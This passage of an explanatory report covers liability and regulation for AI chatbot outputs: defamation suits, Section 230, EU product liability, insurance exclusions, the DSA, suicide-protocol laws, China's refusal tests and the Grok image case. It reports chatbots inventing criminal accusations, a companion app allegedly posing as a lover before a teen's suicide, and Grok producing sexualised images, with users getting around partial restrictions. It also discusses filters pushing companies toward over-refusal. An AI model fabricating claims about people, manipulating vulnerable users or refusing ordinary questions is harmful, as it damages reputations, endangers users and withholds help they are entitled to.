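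She also let Starbuck rely, for now, on the AI's statements about itself. He says it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike, and to giving 2,843,917 users false information about him. Google objected that he could not call the AI a habitual liar and then believe it on these points. Adams conceded that the theory was sensational, a word that *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) takes up. The AI's statements are also poor evidence, since a model can invent a confession as easily as a criminal record. The notices are likely to matter more if the case reaches trial.

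Adams did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion. Claims Journal (2026) noted that she left the first-of-their-kind issues for later. The parties can now demand evidence from each other, presumably including evidence of what Google did with the notices.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have the best facts of the American claimants. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that no government had ever sued the company. Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to readers who apparently believed the statement and acted on it. It claims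 $24.7 million in damages for 2024 alone. If the court treats it as a private figure, it may have to prove only negligence.

The dispute over which court should hear the case lasted nearly a year. Google wanted a federal court, where judges are more likely to dismiss, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had asked too late, so the case belongs in state court. The ruling did not address whether Google had defamed anyone. A late 2025 article in The Verge repeated a report that no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

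### Negligence and defective products

When a user is injured or dies, the claimant can sue for negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. For product liability, the claimant must show that the AI system is a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the company can be liable even if it took reasonable care.

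Causation is often the hardest thing to prove in a lawsuit over a suicide. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anything someone else did earlier. Claimants try to overcome this by arguing that the company could have foreseen the danger, especially to children.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested these claims. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app posed as a real person and as a lover. She also complained about design choices such as weak age checks and no way to exclude indecent content.

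In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product, but only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A missing age check is fairly clearly a matter of design, while a character's opinion about death is expression. Leaving out an output filter is harder to classify, because it is a design choice but the filter's only purpose is to control what the app expresses.

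The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covered the chatbot's output. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE's concern is reasonable, because a court that could hold a company liable for a chatbot's dark story might do the same to a novelist. But a novelist chooses the words and means something by them, and it is unclear who did so here. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds the company's position puzzling,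 because it did not seem to claim to be the publisher either. If a company does call the output its own speech, later defamation claimants can more easily argue that the company is the speaker.

Garcia settled with all the defendants in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on these questions in her case. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported, and the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's order remains an early ruling by one trial judge. Other suits raise similar issues, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, over the death of a teenager who used ChatGPT. The free-speech defence is in dispute again in a suit by a widow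 who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Section 230

Social networks rarely face lawsuits over what their users post, because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects them. It bars courts from treating an online service provider as the publisher or speaker of information from another content provider. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

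Section 230 protects a bank when a customer posts a lie about a neighbour on its online forum, because the customer is the content provider. If the bank's chatbot composes the same lie, it is hard to name a provider other than the bank. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You* that Section 230 does not protect generated content.

An AI company can argue that its model only rearranges what people wrote. Search engines have won with a similar argument. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), an automated Google excerpt ran two neighbouring court cases together, so that a man seemed to be involved in a case of indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, but the words in that excerpt all came from someone else's page. James Keene, a former FBI operative who is suing Google in Illinois, says that one of its AI summaries cited Wikipedia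 for the claim that he was serving a life sentence. According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article said no such thing, which would mean that the claim originated with Google's AI (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)).

Whether Section 230 applies may therefore depend on the output. It fits best when a chatbot repeats a user's words, as Tay did, or quotes a source accurately, and worst when the model makes up an accusation. Most outputs fall in between, combining the user's suggestion, other people's facts and the model's wording.

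Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for what its model says. In *Bouck*, a case about advertising on social media, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the ruling came on a motion to dismiss and does not bind other courts. In Starbuck's case, none of Google's three arguments relied on Section 230. Google's lawyers may have left it out for tactical reasons, but a company sure of this protection would probably have used it, since it could have ended the case at once.

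### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

One question in Garcia's case was whether an AI system is a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether the user installs it or reaches it through the cloud. EU countries must write the directive into their national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether the old directive, from 1985, covered software.

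Claimants do not have to prove negligence. They must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their damage. Several of the changes matter to companies that run chatbots:

- **Who is liable.** The manufacturer includes any company that presents itself as one by putting its name on the product. A bank that sells a bought-in chatbot as its own may therefore count as a manufacturer.
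- **Updates.** A company remains responsible for defects that arise while the software is under its control, including through updates or the lack of them. A substantial modification can bring a product launched before the deadline under the new rules.
- **Evidence.** Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causation if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
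- **Damage.** The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and loss of data that the claimant did not use professionally.

It does not cover purely financial loss, so neither Moffatt nor the pensioner could use it. It also does not cover damage to reputation, so Starbuck would have to rely on the ordinary law of defamation.

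It is still very uncertain whether the new directive covers harm caused by a chatbot's advice. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's highest court reached a similar result under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's advice is also information rather than a product. The claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software, which produced the dangerous sentence in response to her, whereas a newspaper prints fixed text. The claimant's argument seems better,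 especially if a working filter would have stopped the sentence, but no court has decided the point under the new directive.

### What filters and reviewers do to a defence

In a negligence case, a filter is evidence that the company took care. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

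$$B < PL$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, $P$ is the amount of the reduction.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the unsafe outputs that reach the bank's customers causes a loss of $50,000. Each one then has an expected cost of $50, so a filter that stops 400 of the 500 a month prevents $20,000 in expected losses. If the filter costs $5,000 a month, the bank looks careless for going without it. If the bank could stop another 50 by spending $15,000 on extra staff, it would prevent only $2,500 in expected losses, and a court would find it harder to blame the bank for declining. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and when the harm is a child's death, $L$ is so large that almost any filter would be worth its cost. But the example shows why a company can be reasonably careful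 without catching every unsafe output.

Walters lost partly because he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert about the company's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users. A deployer that wants to make a similar defense needs records of what it tested before launch, why it chose its filter thresholds and what its reviewers did with flagged outputs.

A filter that was available but switched off can badly weaken a company's defence. It suggests that the company knew of the risk and that a safer design existed and was affordable. Sierra explained the Gap incident by saying that someone had misconfigured protections that worked for its other clients. In court, that explanation would give a claimant very strong evidence that the precaution worked and cost almost nothing. A bank would face the same problem if its software did not act on the notice that its filter was down.

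A loose filter setting is easier to defend if the company had a good reason for it. The deployer of the history tutor could show that the default threshold blocked accurate lessons about genocide, and that the company tested the higher threshold before using it. Its defense would be weaker if it had raised the threshold only because users complained about blocked replies.

Human review also gives the company knowledge of false outputs. If a reviewer at the bank marks an accusation as false and the chatbot keeps repeating it, the claimant can name a person who knew. A lawyer who recommends reviewing less for this reason would be giving risky advice, since ignoring complaints can itself be negligent, and Starbuck's notices reached Google without any review programme. It is safer to act on what reviewers find. In American federal courts, claimants generally cannot use a later repair to prove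 negligence or a defect, so a company can usually tighten its filter after an incident without that counting as an admission. The Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI raise the separate question of whether a company must also warn someone about a dangerous user.

### How far disclaimers help

Many chatbots come with a notice that AI can make mistakes. OpenAI's warnings helped it against Walters, because they made it less reasonable to take the output as fact. In Keene's case, Google similarly argued that disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, conveyed facts, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026). The argument hasn't worked for Google so far. In September 2026 the judge let part of the case proceed, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Adams likewise refused to rely on Google's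 disclaimers against Starbuck, because she could not tell what they said or which users had seen them.

In 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI Overviews that linked companies to an alleged fraud scheme. A search still returned similar text after the companies sent a formal legal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this, Connor of Deutsche Welle reports. They found that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. The ruling is not final, and in June Google said it would appeal (Foo 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

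A disclaimer therefore helps most when it is prominent, the company can prove that the user saw it, and the user had reason to doubt the answer anyway. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but failed to prove them, because it did not give the tribunal a copy. Disclaimers also help only when the harm depends on someone believing the output. A warning about accuracy does not protect a company when the output is a threat or encourages self-harm. Under the revised EU directive, a company cannot use contract terms to exclude its liability to an injured person.

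### Contracts and insurance

A contract between the bank and its model's developer determines which of them bears the cost of a customer's lawsuit, usually through an indemnity, a promise to pay for legal claims against someone else. The contract does not stop the customer from suing either of them.

Developers' standard terms for business customers tend to favour the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property, but that would not help with a claim over a threat or a false accusation. The customer typically promises to cover claims that arise from its own application or from breaking the developer's rules. The terms also cap what the developer owes, often at about a year's fees. If the bank pays $600,000 a year and loses a $5 million case over harm caused entirely by the model, it could recover at most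 $600,000 under such a cap. Large buyers can negotiate better terms, but a small retailer usually has to accept the standard ones.

Some indemnities depend on filters. Microsoft promises to defend Azure OpenAI customers against copyright claims only if they have put the required safeguards in place, including certain content filters. A deployer that turns off such a filter to improve the model's answers can lose the developer's protection and weaken its own defence.

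A general liability policy in the United States traditionally covers bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. These categories nominally include many of the harms that unsafe outputs can cause. But such policies commonly exclude statements that the company published knowing they were false. If a public figure proves actual malice by showing that the company knew, the policy might therefore not cover the claim.

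Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, while CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which applies to claims based on almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions. Because the exclusions are optional, two banks with otherwise similar policies can have very different protection, and either could lose its cover at the next renewal.

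Other insurers sell the missing cover separately. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from faulty AI tools, including chatbots. Armilla assesses the model first, and the policy pays out if performance later falls below the measured level. This suits a company whose chatbot gets much worse after an update, as DPD's did. It may do little for a bank whose chatbot produced one threatening letter in every few thousand replies from the start, because the measured level would already reflect that error rate.

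## What regulators require of chatbot providers

A regulator can penalise a company over its chatbot even if no customer sues, and liability insurance often does not cover regulatory fines. A court usually asks whether a particular output harmed a particular person, while a regulator is more likely to ask whether the company had assessed the risk and had a working filter, protocol or supervisor in place.

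No single law covers every chatbot. These are the main rules that affect filtering and review:

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "nudification" ban | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU | No sexual images of identifiable people without consent; no child sexual abuse material | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | December 2, 2026 |
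| EU Digital Services Act, top tier | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Assess and reduce risks; yearly outside audit | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | January 2027 for ChatGPT |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, search services, pornography services | Assess risks; protect users from illegal content | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | March 2025 for illegal content |
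| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Suicide protocol; extra protection for minors | Injured users can claim $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher | January 1, 2026 |
| New York companion law | AI companions | Suicide protocol; reminders that the user is talking to software | Up to $15,000 a day | November 5, 2025 |
| China's generative AI security standard | Generative AI services for the public | Keyword library; minimum scores on sampled outputs | Refused registration or suspension, under related rules | November 1, 2025 |
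| FINRA rules | US securities brokers | Supervise and keep communications with customers | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Already in force |

Most of these rules would not apply to the hypothetical bank's chatbot, because it has far fewer than 45 million users and both American laws on companion chatbots exempt customer service bots. But if the bank has an American brokerage, FINRA's rules cover nearly everything the bot tells the brokerage's customers.

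### Bans on particular outputs

The EU amended its AI Act to ban nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. According to the European Parliament's May 2026 summary of the deal, the ban covers systems built to make these images or child sexual abuse material, and the use of AI to make them. It also covers any system that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A company that sells a general image generator in the EU therefore now needs safeguards such as filters, even if it never intended the product for this use.

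Most disputes will probably be about the word "reasonable". Blocking the word "undress" is easy, but a user can ask for a transparent bikini instead. An image of a woman in an opaque bikini may fall outside the ban, even if she finds it humiliating.

Laws on child sexual abuse material are older and stricter. In the UK, possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime whether or not a computer made it. American federal law covers computer-generated images that look just like a real child and altered photos of an identifiable child. A first offence of distributing them carries five to 20 years in prison. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on images that merely appeared to show children, partly because no child had been harmed in making them. Congress responded with narrower laws, including one on obscene images.

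The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of adults without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the law regulates publication, it fits a chatbot that posts its images on a social network much better than one that shows them only to the user who asked. UK law goes further and, since February 6, 2026, has made it a crime to create such an image or ask someone to create it.

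Strict bans on child sexual abuse material may make it a crime for a company to test whether its model can produce it. In November 2025 the UK government proposed to let authorised testers run such tests legally.

### Risk assessment

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to work out what harm they could cause and to reduce it, but it does not list sentences or images that a chatbot must block.

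ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this top tier on August 31, 2026, when the European Commission designated it a Very Large Online Search Engine. OpenAI has four months from the notification to comply, which the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives as "by January 2027". News reports differed on the deadline, with Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, giving the end of November and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) giving the end of December. Before the decision, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* named the wrong category in its headline.

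By then OpenAI must assess the risk that its service spreads illegal content or harms minors, users' mental and physical well-being, fundamental rights, elections or public security. It must reduce the risks it finds, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) may leave out the part of ChatGPT that people use most. The 159.1 million monthly EU users that OpenAI declared are users of its search function, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). For example, the DSA should now apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in an election, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*).

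Stan also explains why calling ChatGPT a platform would have been risky for the Commission. Laws on platforms usually protect a company from liability for what its users upload, so the label would have implied that ChatGPT's replies are somebody else's content. AI companies could make much the same argument under Section 230 in the United States.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. A suicidal user may talk to a chatbot for months without a web search, so if the DSA covered only search, it would not apply to some of the most dangerous outputs.

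The DSA does not specify how good a filter must be or how many reviewers a company needs, but the Commission's cases give some idea of what it expects. On December 3, 2026, it provisionally found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies including better detection, easier reporting by users, and adequate training and resources for human reviewers. The Commission also faulted Meta for leaving the problem largely unchanged through four annual risk reports. A chatbot provider should probably expect similar criticism if it reports the same weakness every year without fixing it.

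The UK's Online Safety Act, enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom, works in a similar way but covers small services as well as large ones. Companies in scope must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the worst kinds, and quickly remove any illegal content they know about. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. The duties are still growing, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned tech firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

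### Prescribed responses to suicidal users

California and New York regulate companion chatbots, which maintain something like a relationship with the user. Both states specify part of how the chatbot must respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

Under California's SB 243, companies that run companion chatbots must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish it on their websites. The protocol must at least refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images, and every three hours it must remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human.

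New York requires providers of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to refer users who express them to a crisis service. Providers must also regularly remind users, including adults, that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general enforces the law, whereas in California an injured user can sue.

It is less clear whether these laws cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. California's definition depends partly on whether the system can meet a user's social needs, which a general assistant arguably can. New York's depends on whether the company designed the system to simulate a relationship, for example by having it remember past conversations and ask unprompted questions about feelings.

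Both laws depend on a filter that recognises suicidal messages, but neither sets a minimum for how many it must catch. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a company with many referrals might have a sensitive filter, unusually distressed users, or a bot that shows the hotline number whenever anyone mentions death. To judge the filter, the state would also need to know how many suicidal users the filter missed.

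### Numerical tests in China

China sets numerical requirements in its standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which began as a technical document in February 2024 and became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must usually register with the authorities and pass a security assessment that relies on it.

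The standard lists 31 risks, from discrimination and breaches of privacy to undermining the political system. A company has to prepare:

- a keyword library of at least 10,000 terms
- at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse

The company then draws at least 1,000 of the 2,000 test questions at random. It must check the model's answers with human reviewers, with keywords and with a classifier, and at least 90% must be acceptable by each method. It also draws at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

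These samples are fairly small. With 300 questions and a minimum of 95%, a model passes if it wrongly answers no more than 15. Suppose a model would refuse only 93% of all such questions. It would wrongly answer 21 of 300 on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{300 \times 0.07 \times 0.93} \approx 4.4$$

so it would still pass about one time in ten. A company that kept drawing new samples could eventually pass with a model that is below the standard.

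The limits are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the test questions are deliberately difficult. If the bank's chatbot wrongly refused 5% of its million monthly messages, it would leave 50,000 customer questions unanswered each month, a hundred times the number of unsafe outputs. Still, a numerical test has an advantage over the DSA's approach, because a company knows before launch whether it has met the requirement.

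China's 2024 text also called for enough staff to monitor outputs, given the size of the service. Under separate 2023 rules, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

### Supervision in finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers in the United States, reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. It has not written a separate code for chatbots. Under its guidance on communications, firms are responsible for what a chatbot tells investors, just as if an employee had written it.

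FINRA's rules require communications with customers to be fair and balanced, and prohibit exaggerated, promissory or misleading claims. A chatbot message telling a pensioner "Move your savings into this fund now, it will double by spring" breaks these rules as soon as it is sent. FINRA does not have to show that the pensioner believed the message or lost money, as she would have to if she sued.

A licensed supervisor generally has to approve a written communication before use if more than 25 retail investors will receive it within 30 days. If 25 or fewer will receive it, it counts as correspondence, which the firm can review afterwards, concentrating on the riskiest messages.

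The distinction between communications that a supervisor should approve in advance and correspondence is hard to apply to a chatbot. No supervisor can approve a sentence before the model writes it, and the wording may differ slightly for each customer. A stock explanation of a fund that the bot gives to thousands of people looks like something that needs approval, while an answer generated for one customer looks more like correspondence. A cautious broker could restrict the bot to approved text about investments and let it generate its own answers only on simpler matters, such as how to reset a password.

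Brokers must generally keep business communications for at least three years, so a chatbot's logs are regulatory records as well as a tool for improving the filter. Brokers also need a filter that detects bad financial advice, which the general-purpose guard models in the Bloomberg tests mostly failed to detect.

### The Grok image case

The sexualised images that Grok made in late 2025 and early 2026 have become the main test of whether regulators can enforce such rules. A user on X could reply to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Reports of this began in May 2025, and by late December the requests had become a trend. Some of the photos showed children, and some users asked for sexual poses or for blood and bruises.

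Several groups tried to estimate the scale. Reuters counted 102 attempts to get Grok to put women in bikinis in ten minutes on January 2. A separate analysis of 24 hours on January 5 and 6 estimated 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies around 3 million images in total, or more than 11,000 an hour. That is nearly double the other hourly rate, but the researchers used different days and definitions.

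In the same sample, 101 images were sexualised and appeared to show children. Scaled up, this gives

$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.6 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}000$$

The estimate of 23,000 is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. That goes further than the sample supports, because the group's definition of "sexualised" included swimwear, and some of those images might not be illegal. It would still be a serious failure if only a small fraction of the 23,000 were illegal.

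xAI restricted the feature in steps, and each step left another way to make the images. On January 9 it stopped Grok's account on X from posting generated images for users who did not pay, but anyone could still use the "Edit image" button on X or Grok's own app and website. On January 14 Elon Musk said that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. The same day, xAI announced that X users could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing. Verified users and users of the separate app could still do so. In March xAI limited image generation on the app and website to paying subscribers, which probably reduced the volume but did not stop anyone willing to pay. People were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June.

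The fastest government response was to block Grok. Indonesia did so on January 10, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on January 16. All three had restored access by February 1, the last two after the company announced or promised new safeguards. The slower proceedings in Europe could lead to much larger penalties, but none has yet produced a decision on the images.

**Ofcom** contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later. In February and March, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts. It also found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X that was meant to be behind an age check. X fixed this problem, which was unrelated to the Grok reports. On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content, dropping for now the duties to protect children from harmful content.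 Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open. Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice of contravention, the step before a final decision.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 and has not reached a decision. X has been in the DSA's top tier for years, so the Commission did not have to designate Grok separately. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

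The Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million in May 2026, 19 months after opening a case against it. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in August 2027. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including failures in its register of advertisements.

Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued xAI in the High Court in London in June after users used Grok to make sexualised images of her. She alleges misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. In July she also asked the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making such images (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). This request may matter more to other companies than the damages she seeks, because granting it would in effect order xAI to run a filter. The court has not announced a ruling on the request.

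Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed the nudification ban, since it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. She is right that X's risk reports should have covered Grok. But the DSA's strictest duties applied to Grok mainly because it was part of X. They would not cover a separate app with a few million users, but the new ban does so directly.

### The UK's gap for one-to-one chatbots

Ofcom is investigating X and not Grok's own app and website, although people made similar images there. The reason is the scope of the Online Safety Act. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks and search engines, where illegal content comes from other users or other websites. As Ofcom (2026) explained in February, the Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it

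1. lets users interact only with the chatbot, not with each other
2. does not search several websites or databases for its answers
3. cannot generate pornography.

Even when a chatbot is in scope, some of the content it generates is not. If Grok posts an illegal image on X, the duties on illegal content apply because other users can see it. If the Grok app shows the same image to one person, those duties generally do not apply. A pornographic image can still trigger a duty to check users' ages, but age checks keep children from seeing the image and do not protect the person depicted. The user who requested the image may have committed a crime, but Ofcom could not investigate xAI for creating illegal images through the standalone service.

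The gap also includes text. If a chatbot that doesn't search the web encourages a user to kill himself in a private conversation, Ofcom has no power over that output, although it would have power over the same words if another person posted them on a forum.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government the power to close the gap. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) opened a consultation on December 8 on how to use this power. The proposal would require more chatbot providers to assess and reduce the risk that their chatbots generate illegal content, with the same maximum fines as for other services. It could also cover image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament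 later that year.

The proposal concerns illegal content, so it may leave out much that is harmful but legal. Encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK, but giving a 14-year-old a dangerously strict diet plan generally isn't. The Act's separate duties on children's safety can cover material about eating disorders on social networks. Unless the government also extends those duties to one-to-one chatbots, a chatbot could still give a child such a diet plan without breaching the Act.

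### The case against mandatory filtering

Critics of mandatory filters worry that fines, like bad publicity, push companies to block too much. A regulator can fine a company heavily for an illegal output that the filter missed, while a user who didn't get an answer about breast cancer or contraception will probably give up. Vaguer rules increase this pressure. For example, the DSA lists "negative effects on electoral processes" as a risk, which could easily lead a cautious company to have its chatbot refuse political questions.

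A more serious worry is that governments will use filters to control what people can say and read. China's standard applies the same keyword library and pass rate to pornography and to criticism of the political system. The maximum refusal rate does not fix this, because the questions a model should not refuse include some about China's political system and history, and a politically unacceptable answer counts against the pass rate. The company therefore has to train the model to give answers that the government likes, which is worse for free speech than a refusal.

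Defenders of the European and American rules can reply that these mostly target content that was already illegal, or require a process and leave the details to the company. A ban on fake nudes of real people does not stop anyone from expressing a political opinion. The laws also contain some protection for speech. The DSA requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights, including free expression, and the Online Safety Act requires platforms to consider free expression when they choose safety measures. Ofcom says it is unlikely to routinely seek court orders to block websites, because of the effect on free expression. And companies already filter their chatbots by their own rules, which users cannot vote on and often cannot read.

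This reply works well for narrow bans. A good nudification filter blocks images that almost nobody would miss, and it greatly benefits the people in the photos. The reply works less well for broad duties to reduce risk, because a promise to consider free expression is much harder to enforce than a fine for missing illegal content. Lawmakers could correct the imbalance by also limiting how often a chatbot may refuse acceptable questions. Of the rules in the table, only China's has such a limit.

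## How content filters judge a model's output

Most rules on chatbots depend on a company being able to recognise a forbidden output, but few specify how. Companies mostly use content filters to do this. The simplest filters compare text with a list of words, while the most elaborate use the whole conversation, a written policy or the main model's internal calculations. Extra context helps with difficult cases but often makes a filter slower and more expensive.

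| Type of filter | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list or hash list | One text or image | Compares it with stored entries | Match or no match |
| Small classifier | One text or image | Calculates all scores in a single pass | A score for each category |
| Guard model | A conversation and a list of categories | Generates a short answer | "Safe" or "unsafe", often with a category |
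| Guard model that reasons from a policy | A conversation and the deployer's own policy | Writes out its reasoning, then an answer | A verdict and an explanation |
| Activation classifier | The main model's internal numbers | Combines them in a small calculation | A score, often before the reply is complete |

### Word lists and hash matching

A word list blocks any text that contains a listed term. It runs quickly and costs little, and anyone can check why it blocked something. But a list that includes "kill" will block advice on killing a frozen computer program and let through "I know where your children go to school", which contains no bad words. Lists work best for strings that should never appear in a product, such as the code name of a merger that a bank has not announced.

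Hash matching does a similar job for images. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and the hashes used for this purpose barely change if someone resizes the picture. The filter looks up each new image's hash in a database of hashes of known illegal images. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI says it checks all images and videos uploaded to its consumer services against a database of hashes of known child sexual abuse material. Hash matching does little against images that a model has just generated, because they are not in any database. OpenAI also runs classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, on the uploads. If a classifier flags an upload, the company temporarily removes it, and a human moderator decides whether it is illegal.

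### Classifiers that score each category

OpenAI's early filter for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave each completion one of three labels: 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive and 2 for unsafe. The filter erred on the side of caution, according to a reply in *How does the content filter work?* on the company's forum. *Applying the content filter* quotes a requirement that developers block completions with label 2.

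The filter was itself a language model. It read the completion and generated a single token, the word or part of a word that such models process at a time. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the filter's confidence in label 2 was available too. The standard code accepted a 2 only if the logarithm of its probability was at least −0.355, which is a probability of

$$e^{-0.355} \approx 0.701$$

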